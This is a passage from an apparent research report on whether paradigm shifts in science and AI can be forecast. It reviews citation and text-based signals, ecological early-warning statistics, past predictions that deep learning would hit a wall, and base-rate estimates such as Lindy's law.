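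Three years is a short time to confirm a paradigm shift. The shifts are also small, since an analysis of the same field with this measure identified 25 likely pivots. To use the measure as a warning, a forecaster would need to know how many of the papers it flags don't lead to a shift.

Min, Bu and Sun (2020), in *Predicting scientific breakthroughs based on knowledge structure variations*, studied the network formed by the papers that cite a discovery. For example, two papers with 100 citations each may differ in whether their citing papers also cite one another. *Identifying citation patterns of scientific breakthroughs* compares breakthroughs with other papers of similar discipline, age, venue and citation count. Most measures of the network did not differ clearly between the two groups. Three showed promise for identifying breakthroughs early, and all three measure how closely the citing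 papers are linked.

A landmark paper can also draw attention to its author's earlier work. Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues measured this effect for 124 Nobel laureates in *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes* (2011). Their "boost factor" divides the citation rate of a scientist's older papers in the years after a given date by the rate in the years before. If each of those papers went from two citations a year to six, the boost factor would be 3. The boost factor peaked before ordinary citation counts changed, but still after the landmark paper.

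Changes in language can reveal a new direction too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications*, compared the text of 668,979 astronomy papers with the text of their references and of the papers that cited them. In 92.0% of cases, the later papers resembled the references more than either group resembled the paper itself, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the paper had consolidated an existing line of work. Only 0.8% showed the opposite pattern, a break between the earlier and later papers. This method also can't be used until a paper has been cited, and they applied it only to papers with at least five citations.

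None of these methods could have forecast a breakthrough, but they might help forecast the shift that follows one. A field can take years to adopt a new approach, as physicists did with the wave theory of light. AI researchers have recently adopted new approaches faster, which leaves less time for citations to help with a forecast.

Mazloumian and colleagues also found that the boosts came in all sizes, with many small ones and a few very large ones, roughly following a power law. They suggested that science behaves like what physicists call a self-organised critical system, such as a pile of sand on which grains keep falling. Most grains cause a small slide or none, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Discontinuities in Citation Relations among Journals*, found a similar pattern in citations between journals from 1994 to 2016 and expected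 the effects of most avalanches to remain local. If science does work this way, the start of a revolution may look just like the start of a minor change, making it hard to forecast. But other processes can also produce power laws, and some of the data on laureates cover too narrow a range of sizes to establish one.

### Predicting new combinations

Some studies do make real forecasts. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), Maillart, Chataing and colleagues tried to predict which pairs of concepts researchers would connect. They built a network for each year of quantum computing research since 1990, linking two concepts if enough papers that year dealt with both. They then trained a program to predict from the shape of the network which links would exist one to five years later.

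The program's AUC was about 0.95, which means that about 95% of the time it gave a randomly chosen pair that would be linked a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that would not. It did similarly well in robotics, advanced materials and brain implants.

Maillart and colleagues forecast links between concepts, which they regard as necessary for a breakthrough. Many of those links soon disappear, and the researchers state that, despite the paper's title, they do not forecast breakthroughs themselves. The program can also link only concepts that are already in the database. In MacIntyre's terms, it might have predicted the flying machine by linking birds with machines, but it could not have predicted the wheel.

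Koneru, McCauley and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of scientific literature as metastable knowledge states*, predicted changes in whole topics. They grouped 19,177 papers, mostly from the social sciences, by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and followed the groups from 2011 to 2018. Groups were more likely to split or merge the next year if their papers drew on several disciplines, or if many papers fitted no group well. Their program, trained on the earlier years, was right in 29 of 43 test cases. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 22.

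This is modest evidence that existing papers contain some information about how the literature will soon change. But topics often split and merge during normal science. One group of papers on corporate finance split around 2018 as attention moved to how individuals spend and invest. That split might interest an economist, but it doesn't necessarily mean that economics had a new paradigm.

### Ideas that collapse

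Another kind of forecast predicts which research areas are about to lose their following. In the early 2000s, work led by the heart researcher Piero Anversa suggested that cells from bone marrow could regenerate heart tissue. The work attracted great attention, but others could not reproduce the findings, and the field's popularity fell sharply. A paper from about the same time on using the immune system to fight cancer was slower to attract attention but then spread widely, and that line of research led to a Nobel Prize in 2018.

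*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* examines whether such cases can be told apart in advance. The researchers studied 28,504 biomedical subfields using two kinds of map, one that places papers with related keywords close together and another that does the same for papers by closely connected authors. They measured the average distance between the papers in a subfield and the papers that cited them. A short distance meant that the subfield owed its popularity mainly to people who worked on similar topics or were closely connected to its authors.

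Subfields were more likely to suffer an abrupt collapse in citations if their ideas had spread less widely, if star scientists wrote a larger share of their papers, or if those scientists' collaborators received a larger share of the funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Collapse was less common in subfields whose results were closer to use in medicine. Funding was slow to follow, and more than 80% of the collapsed subfields kept receiving new grants.

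This is one of the few results to show a measurable sign preceding the event in a sample of thousands of cases, including those with no collapse. It is still far from a precise warning, because the study counted only the most extreme 0.5% of two-year falls in citations as collapses. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all collapses occurred in the tenth of subfields whose ideas had spread least. Their risk in a given period would be five times the average, but still only 2.5%.

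Even if we could predict a subfield's collapse, we still wouldn't know whether a new paradigm would follow or what it would be. Researchers who leave a discredited subfield may scatter across existing ones without adopting a new paradigm. A paradigm can also be replaced without having been a bubble. Physicists replaced the foundations of Newton's physics, for example, even though it had spread about as widely as any theory can.

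### Warning signs from lakes and climates

Ecologists have a more general theory of sudden change. A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser drains into it from nearby farms, then quickly turn murky. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that very different systems, from ecosystems to financial markets, may show the same statistical warning signs before such a tipping point.

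The theory is about how fast a system recovers from small disturbances. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare the system to a ball in a well. If the sides are steep, the ball quickly rolls back after a push. As the system nears a tipping point the well becomes shallower, and the ball returns more slowly. A simple equation describes this:

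next deviation = a × present deviation + new random disturbance

Here *a* is the share of a deviation that remains after one step. If *a* is 0.5, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If *a* is 0.9, the same deviation shrinks only to 7.2, then 6.5, then 5.8. At a tipping point, *a* reaches 1 and the system no longer recovers.

Two statistics reveal the change without anyone having to know what is causing it. One is autocorrelation, the similarity between each measurement and the one before. In this equation it equals a, so it rises towards 1. The other is variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates. It rises because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If the random disturbances have a variance of 1, the variance of the system is:

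variance = 1 / (1 − a²)

This gives about 1.3 when a is 0.5, 5.3 when a is 0.9, and 50 when a is 0.99.

An experiment on a whole lake supports the theory. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to one lake to destabilise its food web, and compared it with a neighbouring lake. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that warning signals were evident in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

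The theory assumes that the system approaches its tipping point slowly. A large random shock can push a still-stable system into a different state, and there may be no warning. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied systems that tip because conditions change too fast for them to keep up, and found that the warning signs, rising variance and autocorrelation, appeared only after a delay. Both statistics can also rise before smooth, reversible changes, so a rise does not always mean that an abrupt change is coming.

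Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had tried such signals on real data. About 68% reported success and only 3% reported clear failure. They warn that this success rate is probably too high, because journals prefer positive results and most of the studies examined tipping points that had already occurred. Journals do publish some failures, such as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), on the collapse of honey bee colonies.

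*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a statistical trap in looking back at past collapses. Among many stable systems, a few may collapse by chance. Just before the collapse, each of those few has drifted a long way in one direction, which raises both variance and autocorrelation even though the system was never losing its stability. A researcher who examines only the systems that collapsed will therefore find warning signs that would have been useless beforehand. Anyone who starts from a famous scientific revolution and looks for trouble in the years before it faces the same problem.

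Nobody seems to have tested variance and autocorrelation as warning signs of a shift in a research field. The social studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed covered finance and changes in areas of society such as politics and transport. The method fits Kuhn's theory well, because in that theory a field gradually loses its ability to absorb anomalies. It is much less suited to a shift caused by an unexpected new method, which resembles a large shock to a stable system.

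Publication data are also sparse, since ten years give only 40 quarterly measurements. If a forecaster estimated autocorrelation from 20 of them, the typical error would be about 0.2, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance. Growth in the literature could also hide a real rise in variance, because measured shares fluctuate less as a field publishes more papers. If half of all papers use some method, the share measured in a sample of seven papers will typically be off by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for a sample of 1,071.

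### Reading what papers assume

The most direct attempt to detect paradigm shifts in AI uses the text of papers instead of their citations. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) argues that researchers change what they state and dispute before they change whom they cite. The paper tests this on two known shifts: from recurrent networks to transformers in language research, and from hand-designed features to deep learning in computer vision.

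For language, they took 39,116 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 23,567 dealt with processing sequences such as sentences, and another 7,367 on unrelated topics served as a comparison. They used a cheap language model to record each paper's type of method, whether it relied on the established approach, whether it disputed that approach, and whether it reported limitations of it. The model was given only the title and abstract. To reduce hindsight, they told it not to use outside knowledge and to quote the words that supported its judgements.

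Ustyuzhanin and colleagues turned these notes into four signals for each quarter:

- Adoption is the share of papers that rely on the established approach.
- Contestation is the share that dispute it.
- Stress is the share that report its limitations.
- Surprise measures how much the mix of methods has changed since the previous quarter.

Surprise is zero if the mix of methods stays the same. If two methods go from an even split to 80% and 20%, surprise is about 0.28 bits.

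They fixed the detection rule before running the test. They averaged each signal over two quarters and compared it with its values in an early baseline period. A signal counted as detected if it stayed more than two standard deviations above the baseline average for two quarters in a row. Standard deviation measures the usual fluctuation, so most ordinary ups and downs don't trigger the rule.

The table gives the results for both fields. AlexNet appeared in the last quarter of 2012 and the transformer in the second quarter of 2017.

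| Signal | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Early 2016, five quarters before the transformer | Declined, with no detection |
| Contestation | Rose, but stayed below the threshold | Early 2013, one quarter after AlexNet |
| Stress | Rose, but stayed below the threshold | Spring 2014, six quarters after AlexNet |
| Surprise | Failed, because it was noisy at first and then nearly silent | Early 2014, five quarters after AlexNet |

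Ustyuzhanin and colleagues emphasise the adoption signal's much larger lead over the disruption index. An observer using that index could not have scored the transformer paper until the second quarter of 2022, 25 quarters after the adoption signal. In vision the lead was 14 to 19 quarters. They acknowledge that most of this lead comes from the index's five-year waiting period. Comparing the signal with the breakthrough itself is a more demanding test, and on that test they claim to have anticipated the shift only in language.

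The study does make a good case for reading texts instead of counting citations. Three versions of the disruption index stayed near zero throughout the change in language research. BERT, a very influential transformer model, scored −0.06, and the original transformer paper had no usable score because its citation records were fragmented. Several faster measures also failed. One of them, the frequency of unusual combinations of references, is the kind of sign De Langhe had proposed, and it gave no signal for the shift in vision.

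Counting a new keyword would also have missed much of the change. Only about a quarter of the language papers that moved away from recurrent networks used the word "transformer", and nobody could have chosen that word as a signal before the design existed. But a forecaster could have decided in advance to track whether papers relied on recurrence.

The language-model labels were fairly accurate. Two people independently labelled about 100 of the abstracts from language research. Where both thought the question applied, they agreed 92% of the time on whether a paper relied on recurrent networks. The combined labels from several language models matched the final human labels for 88% of the relevant papers. Nobody did the same check for vision research.

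### A boom instead of a crisis

Before the transformer, the rule detected a rise in the share of language papers relying on recurrent networks, from a baseline of about 20% to about 61%. Contestation and stress, the two signals closest to Kuhn's idea of crisis, never crossed the threshold in language research. In vision they did, but only after AlexNet had shown that a better method existed. So neither case contains a measured crisis before the breakthrough. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues do not draw this inference from their results, but it agrees with the historical evidence that both shifts were responses to an opportunity.

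The inference is limited because authors use abstracts to advertise their results and may voice their doubts in reviews, in conversation or in the body of the paper. In language research, contestation and stress did move in the expected direction. A lower threshold might have detected these changes, but would also have produced more false alarms.

A forecaster in early 2016 would probably have struggled to use the adoption signal. The obvious interpretation would have been that recurrent networks were winning, and for a while that would have been correct, since Google moved its translation service to them later that year. Adoption had already peaked, but a forecaster could only have learned that from the following quarters' data. The signal may have reflected the earlier, smaller shift to recurrent networks rather than the coming shift away from them.

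The lead of five quarters may also depend partly on where Ustyuzhanin and colleagues chose to end the baseline period, because their rule cannot detect anything before then. They repeated the analysis with 108 combinations of settings, and 74% of the combinations detected the rise in adoption. Those detections fell between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, which are the first quarters after the shortest and longest baseline periods they tried, respectively.

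Choosing what to monitor involves some hindsight too. Recurrent networks were gaining ground in language research at the time, but so were other methods, including word vectors and convolutional networks. Someone applying the same rule to all of them would probably have got several alarms and needed another reason to pick the right one. The rule gave no alarm for the comparison papers on unrelated topics, which is reassuring, but those papers don't show how often a method becomes popular without being replaced soon afterwards.

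Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge the study's main weaknesses. They studied only two cases, both from computer science, and chose them because the shifts were already known. The language model was trained after both shifts, so it may have recognised clues that a reader at the time would have missed. They give no margin of error for the lead times, and they call the work a pilot.

They recommend testing a shift whose outcome is still unknown. Such a test would need to cover many fields, with the methods, thresholds and deadline fixed in advance. If other fields change paradigms about once in twenty years, as AI has by Dhar's count, we would expect about five shifts in 20 fields over five years. That would be enough to identify a signal that constantly raises false alarms, but not enough to measure how often a good signal succeeds.

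## How have past predictions of the end of deep learning fared?

Since 2017, several researchers and journalists have publicly warned that deep learning was reaching its limits. Deep learning is still the standard approach to AI research in December 2026, so none of these warnings has come true in the broad sense. Some of them did identify real weaknesses. Where researchers have overcome those weaknesses, they have mostly used larger or differently trained neural networks.

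### Counting words in 16,625 abstracts

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) based her forecast on how often words appeared in paper abstracts. She and her colleagues at MIT Technology Review downloaded every abstract in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, from its start in 1993 to 18 November 2018.

They found three trends. Around the turn of the century, researchers moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew the most. In the early 2010s, neural networks began to overtake other learning methods, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines (which separate classes of examples with a boundary). In the last few years of the data, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly, which Hao attributes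 to the success of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo.

Hao then placed these trends in a longer history in which a different technique dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end, but he did not name a successor.

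The forecast became bolder in some versions. The era "is coming to an end" in a subheading of an excerpt that a blog posted on the day of publication, but it "may come to an end" in a 2022 copy of the article. Robitzki wrote in the Futurism article *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End* that enthusiasm for research seemed to be dying down. Hao had described a boom in neural networks and had not reported any such decline.

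Deep learning instead spread much further. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and Huxiu's news report *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) describes nearly all mainstream models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, as based on the transformer. The 2020s have three years left, so Domingos could still be right about the decade, but the prediction that the end would come "soon" was wrong.

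### Where the forecast went wrong

The 16,625 abstracts provide little support for the pattern of one technique per decade. They cover only the last 25 of about 60 years, and Hao acknowledges that they represent a fraction of the research done in that time. She also describes steady competition among several methods throughout the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with Bayesian networks dominating one decade and support vector machines the next.

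Even if the pattern were accurate, six decades contain only five changes from one decade to the next. A simple way to extrapolate from so few cases is Laplace's rule of succession. If something happened on s of n occasions, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

In Hao's list, the dominant technique changed on all five occasions, so the chance of another change in the 2020s is 6/7, or 86%. But knowledge-based systems were a form of symbolic AI, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines are both forms of statistical learning. If each pair counts as one paradigm, the technique changed on only three of the five occasions, and the chance falls to 4/7, or 57%. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) instead proposes a 30-year cycle, three times as long as Hao's, and the field is only old enough to have completed two.

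More seriously, Hao did not check whether deep learning was still improving. In October 2018, three months before her article, Google released BERT, which raised the best average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by more than seven points, to about 80 out of 100. A method making gains that large is unlikely to be replaced soon, however long it has been in fashion.

Hao's word counts did show an important trend, the rise of reinforcement learning, which developers later used to train reasoning models. She presented this rise as another shift in a contest between techniques, but developers combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, as DeepMind had already done in AlphaGo.

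### Marcus's ten problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been a persistent critic of deep learning. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with the approach and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall". He wrote that deep learning was unlikely to disappear and shouldn't, but argued that it would need other techniques beside it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines with human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems.

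Marcus thought most of the problems came from a single weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, but used only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to repeat these and some even numbers outside the training set, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network might answer 14 (1110), because even numbers all end in 0 and training had never required it to produce a final 1. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks can generalize between their training examples but not beyond them.

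He had recent evidence too. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. A program that played the video game Breakout failed if someone moved the paddle slightly.

Several of the ten problems have since largely gone away in language models. Marcus complained that deep learning could not learn a word from its definition, and gave the made-up example "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21. Current models can use such a word as soon as someone defines it. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer questions like whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. One of the challenges he proposed was a school science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds,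 on which the best program in a 2016 contest had scored 59%. In 2019 a system from the Allen Institute for AI that relied heavily on BERT and similar models scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions.

Other problems that Marcus raised remain. He objected that nobody could see why a network gave a particular answer, that its answers could not be fully trusted, and that engineers could not guarantee how it would behave in new conditions. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, illustrates the problem of trust. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, the model answered 46% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance, rose from 39% to 51%. False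 answers therefore rose from about 26% to about 28% of all questions.

Of the four remedies Marcus discussed, unsupervised learning helped most. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had recommended this approach, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video. Marcus thought it useful, but did not see it as progress towards open-ended inference, interpretability or easier debugging. Pre-training applies the same idea to text by predicting the next word. Together with scaling, it brought large advances in open-ended inference. Marcus was right, however, that it would not make networks easier to interpret or debug.

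### "Hitting a wall"

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension. Studies of models larger than GPT-3 had found that extra size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than with fluency. He and a colleague had given GPT-3 the start of a story in which a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

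A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. It scored 86% on a standard multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70% for the model behind the first ChatGPT. A reader of Marcus's newsletter raised GPT-4 as an objection to the essay's title. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes its main argument, which nobody can settle without agreeing on what AGI is. But he had also suggested, prematurely, that deep learning might already be reaching the limits of scaling.

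Marcus proposed a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI instead. He cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game whose dungeon is different every time, where a program based on hand-written rules scored about three times as high as the best neural network. He also pointed out that AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, a symbolic technique from the 1950s.

The case for hybrids has become stronger since then. Many language models now do calculations by writing a short program for an ordinary computer to run, because the computer follows the rules exactly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program worked out what followed from them. According to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus said that systems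 with added reasoning steps and tools had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

He has a point that symbolic tools are useful, but a weaker case that they are necessary. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six olympiad problems in ordinary mathematical prose, without a symbolic prover. Tool use also leaves the paradigm largely intact, because researchers still spend most of their effort on training a large neural network, whose output then determines when the symbolic program runs.

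### The bet on transformers

Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush that the transformer, a smaller paradigm than deep learning, would still lead in January 2027.

Rush explained his reasons on the CS224U podcast (2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that nothing important had changed in their core design and that the progress had come from new datasets and training methods. He was interested in S4, a rival architecture, and wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. He did not argue that transformers were in crisis.

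Rush also said, a few months into the bet, that he expected to lose. He reasoned that companies have to plan very large models years ahead, which makes them reluctant to risk a new design, and that chipmakers then build hardware that suits transformers, which makes rivals harder to try. He called it as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. His reasoning resembles the path dependence in Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation, where a new paradigm had little chance while confidence in the dominant one was high.

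Researchers have since made the two sides of the bet harder to tell apart. In a talk published by Latent Space (2024), Dan Fu of the company Together AI explained how. For a text of n words, a transformer stores three tables, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), each with n rows and d columns. It multiplies Q by K to compare every word with every other, rescales the results, and uses them to weight V. If a designer leaves out the rescaling, the order of multiplication no longer matters:

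(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The left side needs an n × n table of comparisons, while the right side needs only a d × d table. With 100,000 words and d = 100, the table has ten thousand entries instead of ten billion. This is called linear attention. A model that reads from left to right can also update the small table after each word, which makes it a kind of recurrent network. Early versions gave worse results and were often slower in practice, but later designs, including S4's successor Mamba, narrowed the gap. Other models, such as Jamba in 2024, mixed the two kinds of layer.

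It has become hard to distinguish a modified transformer from a partial replacement for one, and Kimi K3 could reasonably be called either. According to LeMagIT's *Kimi K3*, the model uses a form of linear attention inspired by Mamba, with a compressed memory and a gate that controls what it keeps, but retains the transformer's queries, keys and values. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear model.

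This ambiguity may be one reason traders on Manifold gave Frankle's side only a 64% chance in April 2026, while forecasters on Metaculus had put a very similar question at 90% in February 2025. K3 was not the best model in any case, scoring 57 on a combined index of tests in July, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The developers of those two models do not publish full designs, but in October Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) still treated attention as the mechanism behind the current AI boom. With less than four weeks left, Frankle is almost certain to win.

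### Forecasts that came true

The best-known successful forecasts came from people who expected existing methods to keep improving. In March 2019, seven weeks after Hao's article, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over roughly the same history as Hao but concluded that general methods which can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He expected this to continue because computing kept getting cheaper.

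In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned that kind of confidence into a measurement. They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell with the computing power C used in training roughly as

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). OpenAI later used a similar curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from much smaller training runs. This was a forecast of progress within a paradigm, but it gave developers a reason to invest in very large models before they existed.

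Hinton and LeCun's support for unsupervised learning is the clearest case in which a sign of trouble correctly indicated where research would go. Labelling data by hand is expensive, so a method that needs ever more labels was bound to reach a limit. This expected limit is close to what Constant calls a presumptive anomaly. Hinton and LeCun also had a candidate solution, which most critics of deep learning lacked or had not shown to work at scale.

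Hinton's other forecasts are a reason not to simply trust successful advocates. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, but Marcus noted in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2017 Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, which developers still use to train every leading model. That year he also proposed capsule networks as an improvement on the convolutional networks then standard for images, but few people use capsule networks today. Contributors to a shift can also be too pessimistic. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention in 2014, privately doubted that neural networks could achieve anything like human-level intelligence, according to Quanta Magazine.

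Confidence in a successor is weak evidence by itself, since the advocates of failed approaches were confident too. Sutton and Kaplan had stronger evidence, a record of improvement as computing power grew. But their forecasts are famous because they came true, and nobody has collected the similar forecasts that failed.

### The record of alarms

| Alarm | Date | Signal relied on | Outcome by December 2026 |
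|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will probably need entirely new methods | 2017 | Dependence on labelled data | Pre-training greatly reduced the need for labels, but backpropagation remains standard |
| François Chollet, then at Google: diminishing returns in vision and speech | December 2017 | Slowing gains where deep learning had already succeeded | Deep learning still leads in both, and made its biggest later gains in language |
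| Marcus: deep learning may be approaching a wall | January 2018 | Ten kinds of problem | Several largely overcome within deep learning; opacity and unreliability persist |
| Hao and Domingos: the era of deep learning may soon end | January 2019 | One dominant technique per decade | No replacement so far |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | Uneven gains from scaling, and the NetHack result | GPT-4 followed within about a year; the claim about AGI is unresolved |
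| Rush: transformers will lose their lead by 2027 | 2022 | A promising rival, and faith in exploration | Almost certainly wrong |
| Press reports: gains from pre-training are shrinking | November 2024 | Disappointing new models | Reasoning models, which already existed, became the norm |

These seven tests are not independent. Marcus cited Hinton and Chollet in 2018, and the same month MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) was sympathetic to his critique. The magazine published Hao's study a year later.

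The record is also weaker evidence against these predictions than it seems, because broad shifts are rare. If AI has had one in seventy years, a signal that doubles the odds raises the chance to only about 3% a year. Even if such a signal had been present for all nine years since Marcus's 2018 paper, the probability of seeing no shift would be 0.97⁹, or about 76%. With no signal, it would be about 88%, so nine years without a shift barely help distinguish a modestly useful signal from a worthless one. They are stronger evidence against confident forecasts. A forecaster who estimated a 20% chance each year should have put the chance of a shift by now at 87%.

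All these outcomes depend on treating deep learning as a single paradigm. If paradigms are defined more narrowly, as Dhar does, the one that Hao called deep learning did give way in the 2020s, much as Domingos expected. Marcus's 2018 paper would also look more accurate under that definition. He described deep learning "as it is primarily used" as a technique for classifying patterns, mostly with labelled examples, and developers no longer build their leading systems that way.

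## Can the timing be estimated without crisis signals?

Forecasters can estimate when a paradigm will end from its age or from how often such changes have happened before, without judging how well the field is doing. A crisis signal is worth following only if it improves on these estimates.

### Estimating from age

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He grants that need for the sake of argument and uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for poorly understood processes, to estimate how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. The law gives something that has lasted t years an even chance of lasting another t years.

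The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose we come across a process at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction f of its life already over is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the process is t years old, its whole life will be t / f years. It has at least s more years left if t / f is at least t + s, which means that f is at most t / (t + s). Since all values of f are equally likely, the chance of that is:

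P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

This equals one half when s = t, so the median remaining life is t. It equals three quarters when s = t / 3, so the process has a 25% chance of ending within a third of its present age. Alexander illustrates the idea with geysers in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a visitor to arrive in the hour before the next eruption. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives a six in seven chance that it will erupt within the hour.

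Alexander dates transformers to 2017, nine years ago, which gives a median wait of nine years for a comparable advance and a 25% chance of one within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago, which gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance within a little over five. He points out that many people expect AGI to take about three to five years without a new paradigm. But an advance as large as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs, so the chance of AGI by this route within that time is lower than 25%.

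These figures look more precise than they are. For transformers, the 50% range for the wait is three to 27 years, and the 90% range is about six months to 171 years.

The formula would have done reasonably well on the bet between Frankle and Rush. In April 2026 it would have given the transformer about a 92% chance of surviving until January 2027, while traders on Manifold gave it 64%. In February 2025 it would have given about 80%, while forecasters on Metaculus gave 90%. Frankle, who bet on the transformer, is almost certain to win, so the formula's forecast was better than Manifold's but worse than Metaculus's.

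### Estimating from past changes

The other method assumes that changes arrive at random at a constant average rate, r per year. The chance of at least one in the next s years is then:

P(change within s years) = 1 − e^(−rs)

We can estimate the rate from Alexander's own list of six landmarks that led to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. The table uses 1955 as the starting date and compares several ways of counting the landmarks with the estimates from age.

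| Method | Average gap | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate: all three advances after 2010 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 4 years | 82% |
| Rate: all five advances after 1955 | 14 years | 4 years | 10 years | 47% |
| Rate: only 1967, 2010 and 2017 | 24 years | 7 years | 16 years | 32% |
| Rate: only 1967 and 2010 | 36 years | 10 years | 25 years | 22% |
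| Age: transformers | – | 3 years | 9 years | 50% |
| Age: deep learning | – | 5 years | 16 years | 36% |

The constant-rate estimates for 2035 range from 22% to 82%, although they all use the same list. Much of the difference comes from how large a change must be to count. The rest comes from the starting date, because a count that begins in 2010 leaves out the 43 years in which the list has no entries.

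The list omits expert systems and statistical learning, which were developed in those years, because they are not ancestors of today's language models. It also omits some advances that are, such as backpropagation (1986) and attention (2014). Adding those two would shorten the median wait from ten years to seven. Most of the entries added to neural networks without replacing anything. A forecaster who wants to know when the field will give up its present methods should count only replacements, which are rarer.

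Estimates based on the current paradigm's age avoid some of these choices, but they still depend on which event marks its start. If reasoning models were as important as transformers, the last comparable advance came only about two years ago, and the median wait for the next falls from nine years to two.

If all we know is that one change has happened in t years, and we initially consider every order of magnitude for the rate equally likely, averaging the constant-rate estimates gives exactly the Lindy's law formula, t / (t + s). Lindy's law is therefore a reasonable choice for someone with almost no information, but any method that uses more information should do better.

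### Objections to both estimates

Lindy's law and Kuhn's theory conflict on how a paradigm's age affects its risk of ending. Under Lindy's law, the risk falls with age, and the chance that a paradigm ends within the next year is 1 / (t + 1), where t is its age in years. That gives 50% for the transformer in 2018, when researchers were just starting to adopt it, and 10% now. Kuhn thought that a paradigm eventually runs into problems it cannot solve, so the risk should at some point rise with age. Both could be true at different stages. In Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation, many paradigms ended within a few years, while the successful ones lasted a long time and then declined.

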